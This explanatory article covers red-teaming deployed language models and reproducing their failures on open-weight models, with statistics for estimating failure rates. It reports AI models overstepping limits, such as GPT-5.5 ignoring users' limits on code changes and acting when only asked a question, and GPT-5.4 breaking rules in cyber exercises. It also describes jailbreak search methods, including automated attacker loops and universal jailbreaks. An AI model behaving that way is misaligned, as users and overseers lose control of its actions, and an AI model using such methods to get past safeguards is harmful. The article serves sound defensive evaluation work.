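# Testing deployed language models from outside and reproducing their failures on open-weight models

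## The two methods and how they fit together

Most companies that offer language models to the public through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs) keep the inner workings of their best models secret. Outside researchers can study how these models fail in two ways. They can send a model inputs and read its outputs, or they can reproduce the same kind of failure on an open-weight model, whose internals anyone can download, and look for the cause there. The first method gives evidence about the product people use but reveals little about why it fails. The second lets researchers investigate the cause, but in a different model. Much of the work is combining the two methods by testing whether an explanation found on one model also holds for the other.

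A harmless case from 2025 illustrates both methods. Users asked ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-5, for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that the chatbot kept offering horses, unicorns and sea animals and taking each one back, until it eventually gave a sensible answer. Anthropic's Claude did not do much better. Google's Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly and mentioned a blog post about the phenomenon.

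A tester can repeat the question a hundred times and still have several explanations that fit the replies. Theia Vogel, the researcher who wrote that blog post, offered two for the false premise that a seahorse emoji exists, and duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes them. Many people may misremember a seahorse emoji, and their posts may be in the training data. Or the models may be generalising, because so many sea creatures have an emoji that one more is a reasonable guess.

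Neither story explains why the model repeatedly writes a wrong emoji and corrects itself. The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* offers an explanation, which it credits to Brian Huang. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Before each token, its layers build an internal vector, *h*, and the output layer takes the dot product of *h* with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. A higher product makes a token more likely. To print "hello", the layers must build an *h* close to the stored vector for "hello". For the seahorse emoji, they build something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no stored vector matches it, so the output layer can only return a nearby emoji, such as a fish or a horse. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model corrects it in the next words and the cycle starts again.

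This is a good explanation, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it directly on GPT-5, because *h* stays on the company's servers. On a model with downloadable weights, a researcher can inspect *h* at every layer.

### Models, training and access

A deployed model is a language model that a provider offers to users through a product or an API, together with whatever the provider has put around it. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) list what may sit between the user and the model: a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's first message), filters, web search, personalisation, unseen reasoning steps, and the decoding strategy (the rule for picking a token from the model's probabilities). They argue that outsiders therefore cannot reliably attribute a deployed model's behaviour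 to the language model within it. In the seahorse case, for example, Gemini and Meta AI may have answered well because of something in their models or because a web search turned up the blog post, and a user would see the same reply either way.

An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numerical parameters set during training) anyone can download and run. Michaelov and colleagues also ask for the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probability for every possible next token. A model can meet all these conditions without being fully open, because its developer may withhold the training data, the training code and the checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). The developers of Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM publish all three. In the seahorse case, any open-weight model is enough for reading *h*.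 But to find out whether a model learned from people's false memories that the emoji exists, a researcher would want to search the training text, which only a fully open model allows.

After a first stage of training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text, including hate speech. Developers then train it further. *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this step in simple terms. A person marks a hateful reply as bad, and the developer uses that feedback to adjust the network so that such replies become less likely. Training a model to refuse or avoid harmful output is called safety training, and it is part of a wider stage that developers call post-training. Safety training changes the model's weights, whereas safeguards are the filters, monitors and instructions that the provider runs around the model. Someone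 who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets its safety training but none of the safeguards of any product built on it.

A failure is an output or action that conflicts with the model's stated behaviour. Some failures need an attacker, who might use a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Others arise in ordinary use, and post-training can introduce them. CSET attributes two such failures to post-training: the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back a version of ChatGPT in April 2025, and the strange fixation on goblins that GPT models developed in April 2026. Red teaming is the deliberate search for failures. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) defines it as the systematic probing of AI systems for safety failures, security vulnerabilities and violations of trust.

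How far a red team can get depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information or control, such as token probabilities, the model's intermediate reasoning, or the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). With white-box access, the tester can read and change the weights and the internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of leading AI companies, reports that most current third-party evaluations are black-box. Whether black-box access is enough to judge whether a model is safe is disputed. The paper's definition of white-box access also includes access to the training data. Most open-weight models don't meet that definition,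 because downloading them gives access to the weights and activations but not the training data.

### The loop

Michaelov and colleagues sort research questions by the kind of model that can answer them, which suggests using closed and open-weight models for different purposes. A closed model is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, since a chatbot only has to produce an output once to prove that it can. It is also the right model to study when the question is about harm to the product's users. They conclude that closed models cannot be used to explain the mechanism behind a behaviour, and that open-weight models "sometimes" can, because the explanation may also require training data or code. A red team usually wants to establish both that the product fails and why, so it has to go from the closed model to an open one and back, in six steps.

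1. Observe the failure on the deployed model, and record the exact input and output, the product and the date.
2. State the failure precisely. "ChatGPT goes haywire over seahorses" is an anecdote. "Asked for an emoji that does not exist, the chatbot prints three or more wrong ones before the reply ends" is a claim that a second tester can check, and whose failure rate (the share of attempts that end in a failure) both can measure. Somebody or something must also act as judge and decide which replies count, whether a person, a fixed rule or another model.
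3. Reproduce the failure on a stand-in, an open-weight model that takes the place of the deployed one. Researchers fix and record the version, the settings and the surrounding instructions, so that they can later change one factor at a time.
4. Find the cause in the stand-in, by intervening. If the vector *h* causes the wrong emojis, then altering *h* should alter which emoji comes out, and altering unrelated activations should not.
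5. Predict something new from that cause, about inputs that nobody has yet tried on the deployed model. The best predictions are those on which rival explanations disagree. If models generalise from other sea creatures, the chatbot should stumble over any plausible animal that lacks an emoji, including those that nobody claims to remember. If they repeat people's false memories, it should stumble only where people misremember.
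6. Test the prediction on the deployed model. Black-box access is enough for this, which is what makes the procedure feasible for outsiders. A failed prediction sends the researcher back to the fourth step, or to the second if the description of the failure was wrong.

The last two steps matter most. A researcher who stops after the third has shown only that two models produce the same symptom, which can have different causes. One who stops after the fourth has explained only the stand-in. The explanation would fit the original failure anyway, because the researcher chose a stand-in that failed in the same way. Evidence about the deployed model has to come from a test on that model whose result could contradict the explanation. Even a correct prediction isn't proof, because a cause nobody considered might predict the same thing.

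The deployed model may also change between the first step and the last. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which models had to decide whether a number is prime. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. The two GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so their comparison can't be repeated. A prediction that fails on a newer version may have been right about the older one. It helps to repeat the original observation on the same day as the final test.

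Some causal experiments can be run on the deployed model itself. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an automated pipeline in which one model reads another model's responses and flags the unexpected ones. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged response. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, samples the target again and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes. An independent judge scores how well the results support the proposed explanation. The pipeline doesn't need access to the weights, but it can only find causes in the prompt. It can show that removing a sentence changes the reply, without showing what inside the model responds to that sentence. For a red team, such experiments mainly improve the second step by removing details of the input that make no difference.

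### How the stand-in relates to the target

What a reproduction is worth depends on how the stand-in relates to the model it replaces, and there are three possibilities.

Sometimes a company builds its chatbot on an open-weight model, and the researcher can download the same weights that the company runs. What the researcher learns about the weights then also applies to the deployed model, and only the provider's safeguards, instructions and settings remain unknown. Michaelov and colleagues note that settings such as hardware, software versions and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) can all affect behaviour, and providers of closed services rarely disclose them.

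In other cases the stand-in is a related model, either an open-weight model from the same developer or one trained on the target's outputs. Because the two models share methods, data or learned answers, a cause found in the stand-in is a reasonable hypothesis about the target, but it still has to pass the test in the sixth step.

The open-weight stand-in is perhaps most often an unrelated model, trained by another developer on different data. Experiments on it can show that a mechanism can produce the failure in some language model, but that only makes the mechanism a candidate explanation for the target's failure.

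Negative results from an unrelated stand-in are even harder to interpret. Lindsey reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus could, under some conditions, detect a disturbance in its own internal activations and identify its content. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tested for the same ability in a very large open-weight model from Meta and did not find it under a strict criterion, which required the model to both detect the disturbance and identify it correctly. The paper concludes that size and post-training in general are not enough, and suggests that something particular to Anthropic's post-training may be responsible. That may well be right, but Llama differs from Claude in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause, and the result leaves the original finding about Claude unchanged. How often failures carry over between unrelated models has to be measured.

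### Origins in attacks on image classifiers

The idea of working on a substitute predates chatbots and comes from computer security. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) studied image classifiers that companies hosted online, which take an image and return a label. They wanted to make adversarial examples, which are images with a small alteration, often invisible to people, that causes the classifier to return the wrong label. Known methods for computing these alterations required access to the classifier's internals, but the team could see only the labels it returned.

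So they trained a substitute. They began with a small set of images, for instance ten of each handwritten digit, had the target label them, and trained their own network on those labels. They then made new images by shifting each existing one slightly in the directions that changed the network's output for its label, sent these to the target for labelling, and trained again. Each round gave the substitute more information about the target's boundaries between labels. They then computed adversarial examples on the substitute, whose internals they knew, and submitted them to the target. A classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them. With simpler substitutes, the rates were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same two figures for an attack that needed only 800 queries. The method depends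 on adversarial examples carrying over between models, which the paper says often happens even when the models differ in design or training data, as long as both learned the same task.

Red teaming of language models became a research subject in 2022, with papers by Perez and colleagues and by Ganguli and colleagues, which Dheekonda and colleagues still cite as references for the practice. A red team that uses the substitute idea today changes it in two ways. First, it seldom builds the substitute, because it can download a capable open-weight model in an afternoon. Papernot and colleagues had fitted their network to the target's own answers, and found that its gradients (the directions in which small changes to an input move the output most) were correlated with the target's. Downloading a model saves a lot of labour, but the model resembles the chatbot under test much less because it hasn't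 been fitted to the chatbot's answers. Second, the purpose is different. An attacker only needs the altered image to work, whereas a researcher who wants to explain a failure needs the two models to fail for the same reason, which is a much stronger requirement than failing on the same input.

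## How red teams test a model they cannot inspect

Users found the seahorse failure by accident. A red team has to search for failures methodically and record each one in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.

### Scope, surfaces and hypotheses

A red team first decides whether it is testing the model or the product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asked three OpenAI models to take over a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, but not whether a customer could get the products to do it. A tester would have to leave the safeguards on to learn that.

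The team also has to define what counts as a failure before it sees any replies. Many teams look for universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes as jailbreaks that work across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each one. Teams differ on how many requests are enough, so two teams could report different counts from identical replies. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, required success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The universal jailbreak that AISI reported for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied.

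With a loose definition, testers can also count acceptable responses as failures. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policy allows such translation.

Next the team lists the surfaces, meaning the places where text can enter the system:

- The chat product comes with the provider's own instructions, and it may treat users differently. ChatGPT applies extra content protections to users whom OpenAI believes may be under 18.
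- The API gives developers more control. They can, for example, change when an OpenAI model must ask for confirmation before a risky action.
- Tools and uploaded files bring in text that the user didn't write. A web page or document can contain instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection.
- Memory can carry details from yesterday's test into today's, so a tester should switch it off or record what it contains.
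- A fine-tuning service lets the tester change the model itself, which goes beyond black-box access.

Then the team writes down hypotheses about likely failures. The provider's own documents are a good place to start. When OpenAI examined coding sessions with GPT-5.5, it found the model treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits that users had set on code changes, and acting when users had only asked a question. A team can test for the last of these by asking the model why a function is slow and checking whether it edits the function. For jailbreaks, a team can draw on published techniques, more than 60 of which FAR.AI has compiled.

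### Where the test inputs come from

A human expert starts with a prohibited request or a suspected weakness, reads each reply in full, and uses it to decide what to try next. Even a hesitant refusal can guide the next attempt, though a scoring rule would treat it like any other refusal. The expert stops when time runs out or they find a case worth reporting.

People are good at finding new kinds of failure. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that automated pipelines don't naturally arrive at some strategies humans discovered, such as spreading an attack over several turns, and that these strategies transfer well to other models. When a trick works on one topic, humans also try it on others. But their time is expensive, and they often miss inputs that work but look unnatural to a reader.

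A second language model can replace the expert. In Panfilov and colleagues' set-up, the attacking model receives one prohibited request and a description of the red-teaming task. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model grades the reply. The prompt, reply and grade go back into the attacker's context before it writes the next prompt. The loop ends after a fixed number of attempts, at most 25.

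This is practical to run over hundreds of requests, and the paper cites evidence that the most capable attacking models perform about as well as experienced human red-teamers. But the attacker works from examples that people wrote, so it tends to stay close to known strategies, and it starts over with each request. Many safety-trained models also refuse to play the attacker at all.

A team can save money by using a cheap judge during the search and leaving the careful grading for the end. When the researchers kept the attacker fixed and swapped the judge inside the loop, better judges were better at picking out the single most promising prompt, but the share of requests on which at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded hardly changed.

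Automated search varies the input to a model and has a judge grade each reply, either with a score or as a pass or fail. It starts from a text or a library of components, which it changes or combines according to a rule, and it stops when it reaches a target score or exhausts its budget. Search can cover combinations that no person would think to try, but only those its rule can generate. Because it optimises for the judge's grades, it also finds replies that the judge grades wrongly.

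Human guidance made FAR.AI's attacks much more effective. FAR.AI tested each model with 1,000 attacks that software assembled at random from the published techniques and 500 that experts helped compose. The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the guided ones produced 385 and 231. If each jailbreak is a separate attack, about 6% of the random attacks on Grok succeeded, compared with 77% of the guided ones.

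In practice, teams combine manual and automated prompting. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* gives a reporter's eyewitness account of four AISI experts questioning a chatbot about a biological weapon. They began by hand, and when the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts. The chatbot eventually complied.

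### From a hit to a repeatable case

Testers must judge whether a reply that looks like a failure really is one. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (May 2024) describes an early AISI test that had most of what a good judging procedure needs. The researchers used one public set of questions and one they had written themselves, repeated each attack five times, and combined an automated grader with human experts. They also asked questions without any attack, which gave them a baseline. Without one, a tester might credit the attack with a reply the chatbot would have given anyway.

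Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, so getting it to comply may not matter much if its answer is useless. OpenAI checked for this loss of capability using the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

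Asking the model whether it did something wrong is a poor substitute for a judge. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found unprovoked rule-breaking in 67 of 475 runs of cybersecurity exercises with GPT-5.4. The five models in the test described such behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI's automated monitor may also have missed cases, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds.

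After confirming a failure, the tester shortens the input that triggers it. Suppose the chatbot starts listing wrong emojis at the end of a forty-sentence conversation about a child's aquarium project. The tester cuts the conversation in half and tries each half alone. If one half still produces the failure, the tester keeps it and cuts again. If neither does, the tester divides the text into smaller pieces and removes them one at a time, leaving out each piece whose removal doesn't stop the failure. The process ends when removing any one of the remaining pieces makes the failure disappear. Software engineers call this delta debugging. It doesn't guarantee the shortest possible input, because the failure might persist when two pieces are removed together even if it disappears when either is removed alone.

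Shortening an input while preserving its failure is harder with a language model than with ordinary software. The same input can fail on one try and not on the next, so each cut needs several samples. Testing forty single-sentence deletions with twenty samples each takes 800 queries. The failure can also change into a different one as the input gets shorter. A shortened conversation might produce one wrong emoji without the corrections that were part of the original failure, and a careless judge would still count it. The tester therefore has to apply the original definition of the failure at every cut.

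The shortened input contains fewer possible causes of the failure, and it is easier to run on a stand-in model that lacks the product's tools or long context. The tester should also keep the original conversation, because the shortened version may no longer resemble anything a user would type.

The log has to contain everything that someone else would need to repeat the test:

- the date and time, the product or API, and the exact model name
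- the type of account, and any memory, files and tools in use
- the settings, including reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it answers) and any system prompt that the tester supplied
- the full transcript of every attempt, including those that didn't fail
- the judge's instructions and verdicts

Testers should take care even when recording the model's name. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model, so the model selected at the start may not be the one that answered. For tests of agents, which act through tools over many steps, the log should also describe the test environment. In AISI's simulated network, a misconfigured router gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended.

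### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Both humans and attacking models have to outwit the target in some sense. Panfilov and colleagues tested what happens when the target is more capable than the attacker, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. To create the attackers, they fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to stop refusing. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each pair, the team ran up to four published attack methods on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and kept the result of the most successful method. A separate judge graded all the replies afterwards.

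The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering. The researchers suspect that persuasion partly explains this, though a correlation can't establish it. Targets with higher scores were mostly harder to break, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target scored higher than the strongest attacker.

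To describe this with one curve, the researchers converted each score *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The capability gap *δ* is the attacker's logit minus the target's. For each target they then fitted a straight line:

logit(success rate) = *kδ* + *b*

The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. A curve fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also predicted the results well for the closed reasoning models, which were not used to fit it. Where the target was far ahead, with a gap below −3.5, success rates were at most 20%.

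To forecast how human testers would perform, the paper uses the median line across targets (*k* = 1.73, *b* = −0.79) and assumes that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. On that line, the human would succeed on about 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, 31% against one that also scores 89.8%, and 7% against one that scores 96%.

These figures should be treated with caution. No humans took part, so the human tester is represented by an assumed test score. The forecast is also sensitive to small differences near the top of the scale. Raising the target's score from 96% to 98% cuts the forecast from 7% to about 2%, yet a two-point difference on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence about how a model will respond to manipulation. Four early Llama models from Meta were also much harder to break than their scores predicted, which the researchers attribute to the models'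 safety training. A human expert could also make more than 25 attempts and use more than four methods.

The direction of the forecast seems more believable than the numbers. If it is right, people working alone will find less as models improve, and red teams will need capable models of their own. The paper also concludes that providers should retest existing products whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model, because attackers can use it too.

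### Tests of frontier models in 2026

Expert testers were still succeeding in 2026, but it took them longer. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive model generations.

SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, published unusually exact dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The table lists SecureBio's test alongside others from the same year.

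| Tester and target | Set-up | Published effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Malicious cyber queries from OpenAI, including tasks for agents | Six hours of expert work | A universal jailbreak. A configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final fix |
| AISI on GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Access to the safety monitor's reasoning, the policy wording and live filter labels | Several rounds, with jailbreaks often found within hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
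| Four private teams on GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | A special API that mirrored the product, with the monitor's reasoning and filter labels | More than a month from 3 June | OpenAI reports that it mitigated all findings before launch |
| FAR.AI on four models (FAR.AI) | Combinations of published techniques | 1,500 attacks per model | 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
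| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra (SecureBio) | Versions with safeguards on and off | 26 October to 13 November | Missing refusals in one early version, which OpenAI then corrected |

FAR.AI and AISI got different results on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results are compatible because the tests differed. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak after spending more than $14,200, whereas finding one cost it about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round. AISI could see the monitor's reasoning about each attempt, and OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI reported. FAR.AI was testing resistance to publicly documented techniques, a standard it calls a floor, so its result shows only that one method failed within one budget.

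Jailbreaks can remain even after a large automated search. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. AISI's experts still found jailbreaks that the safeguards didn't stop, and the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. This qualifies the forecast about human testers, but only partly, because AISI's experts had information that ordinary attackers lack and could use automated tools.

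Outside testers also have limited time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. SecureBio had 15 weekdays in all, but it received the updated launch candidates on 6 November, a week before its final report was due. During a longer test, however, the provider may keep changing the model.

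### Practical limits on outside testers

Testers without an arrangement with the provider have to use the product as customers do. Providers limit how often an account can send requests, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these rate limits may keep testers from collecting enough replies for statistically significant results. For agents, the length of each run can limit testing more than rate limits do. In AISI's network test, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. Ten such runs in sequence would take nearly 18 days and cost about $4,300.

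A red team's traffic also looks much like an attacker's. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may review it and then restrict, suspend or ban it. Testers may not notice a restriction as readily as a ban. OpenAI wrote in a September 2026 post about Astra that it refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A team's early probing can therefore change the system it tests later. If refusals increase over a week, the later inputs may have been weaker, or the account may have moved to a stricter setting. Repeating a fixed set of borderline control questions each day would help reveal a change in setting. AISI has avoided some of this problem because OpenAI agreed in 2025 to switch off certain mitigations and enforcement during AISI's tests.

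Filters make refusals hard to interpret. On GPT-5.6 Sol, classifiers monitor the model's internal activations and can pause a reply while a second check decides whether to block it. The tester sees the answer stop but cannot tell whether the model or a filter stopped it. In a SecureBio test about evading screening, one early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests when the external biological filters were disabled. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. A customer testing the complete product would have seen only refusals, with no way of knowing that the model itself rarely refused.

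Terms of service also restrict red teams. OpenAI prohibits malicious cyber activity on all its products, and it may also act against dual-use work, which serves both defence and attack, when it sees a pattern of escalation. Red-teamers escalate deliberately, so OpenAI may act against their accounts even when their intentions are good. OpenAI runs a programme that gives verified security researchers wider access, still with monitoring. Researchers in the programme avoid some refusals, but they test a more permissive configuration than the one the public uses.

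## Estimating how often a deployed model fails

Suppose a red team asks a chatbot 200 times for emojis that do not exist and gets 6 bad replies (the numbers are invented). The failure rate in this sample is 3%, which is only an estimate of how often the product fails. The estimate can be badly wrong, mostly because testers treat repeated questions as if they were new ones and because judges make mistakes.

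### Rates per attempt and per prompt

The failure rate used so far is the rate per attempt, meaning the share of attempts that fail. The rate per prompt is the share of prompts that fail under a stated rule, usually at least once in a fixed number of tries. In an invented example, a team sends 100 prompts ten times each and gets 30 bad replies, all from the same 6 prompts. The rate per attempt is 3% and the rate per prompt is 6%. If the 30 bad replies had come from 30 different prompts, the rate per attempt would still be 3%, but the rate per prompt would be 30%. A reader who sees only one of these rates can't tell whether a few prompts cause the failures or many prompts each fail occasionally.

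Each prompt also has its own failure probability, *p*, which a tester can estimate by sending it many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that many prompts have a *p* below 1% but above zero, including jailbreak attempts that the model nearly always refuses. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one failure is:

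1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that fails on a prompt 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred.

The formula holds for a single prompt, but it overstates the risk when testers apply it to an average over prompts that fail at different rates. Suppose half of a set of prompts never fail and the other half fail 2% of the time. The average is 1%, as before. If someone picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of at least one failure is ½ × (1 − 0.98^100), or 43%. That chance never passes 50%, however often they send the prompt, because half of the prompts never fail.

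The correct calculation applies the formula to each prompt and then averages the results. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes this as 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*k*], where E is the average over prompts. That paper is about solving problems rather than provoking failures, but the mathematics is the same. When *k* is large, most of the further growth in this average comes from prompts whose *p* is close to zero, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows. To predict what a persistent user will find, a tester therefore has to know how *p* varies between prompts.

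### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing a standard error next to every score. For an observed failure rate *r* in *n* independent attempts, it is:

standard error = √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *r*. If a team repeated its whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. For 6 failures in 200 attempts, the interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%.

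This method relies on an approximation that is good for thousands of attempts and poor for small samples. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can compute. With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

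(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the same 6 failures in 200, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. Its lower end is more than double the previous one, which matters if someone claims that the failure rate is below 1%.

The usual interval is least reliable when a test finds no failures. The standard error is then zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the team had proved that the model never fails. A simple alternative is to take about 3/*n* as an upper 95% bound on the failure rate, where *n* is the number of independent attempts. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the largest *p* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about 3/*n*. A hundred clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about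 30,000 clean attempts. OpenAI reports that a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on none of the benchmark tasks after the company strengthened the safeguards, but the strength of that result depends on the number of tasks.

A popular product can fail many times even when the bound on its failure rate is low. A rate of 0.3% would produce 3,000 failures in a million requests. Jones and colleagues tried to address this problem by extrapolation. They estimated *p* for each of 100 to 1,000 test prompts, converted it to the score −ln(−ln *p*), and took the ten highest scores. They then fitted a straight line to these scores, relating each one to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They extended the line to forecast the highest *p* among many more prompts.

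For sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding where to look next, but too rough to certify a product. Most of the experiments also used token probabilities, which many providers don't disclose, so a tester with black-box access would have to sample every prompt many times. The method also assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution, which is hard to defend when attackers adapt.

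### Repeated answers to the same prompt

All these intervals assume independent attempts. Ten answers to one prompt aren't independent, because a prompt that has failed once is more likely than others to fail again. The within-prompt correlation, *ρ*, measures this dependence. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or always passes.

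*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey sampling for the resulting loss of information. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation of *ρ* between answers to the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1). Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. For example, if each of 100 prompts gets 10 answers and *ρ* is 0.5 (invented numbers), the design effect is 5.5 and the 1,000 answers are worth about 182 independent ones. If 5% of the answers are bad, the confidence interval is 1.8% to 8.2%, compared with 3.6% to 6.4% under the usual formula.

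Collecting more answers to the same prompts barely helps. With 100 answers to each prompt, the team has 10,000 answers, but they are only as informative as 198 independent ones, and more repeats could never raise that number above 200. With the same number of queries as the original test, the team could have sent 1,000 different prompts once each. Those prompts would have to differ in substance, which is why *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of a question as one group. Estimating *p* for each prompt still requires repeated answers, so a team may want to test many prompts first and then collect many answers to those on which the model seems to fail often.

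Evaluators don't need to know *ρ* in advance. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each prompt and computing the standard error from those averages, as if each prompt were one observation. When the prompts come in groups, he uses a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly the results within a group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum.

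Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, warns that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. A changed score alone therefore doesn't show that a provider has changed its model.

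If all 1,000 answers in the example were fine, the cautious choice would be to apply the rule of three to the 100 prompts, because a test without failures gives no information about *ρ*. The upper bound is then 3/100, or 3%, rather than the 0.3% obtained by counting answers.

Some testers try to remove random variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested. In one of his examples, a model that averages 67% on true-or-false questions at the normal setting scores 75% at temperature zero. A red team that wants to measure the failure rate customers experience should use the same temperature as customers.

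### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss real failures and flag acceptable replies. Let *t* be the true-positive rate, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. From here on, *p* is the true failure rate over all replies. The judge then flags a share *q*:

*q* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

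*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges. It works only if the judge is better than guessing, meaning *t* is larger than *f*, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

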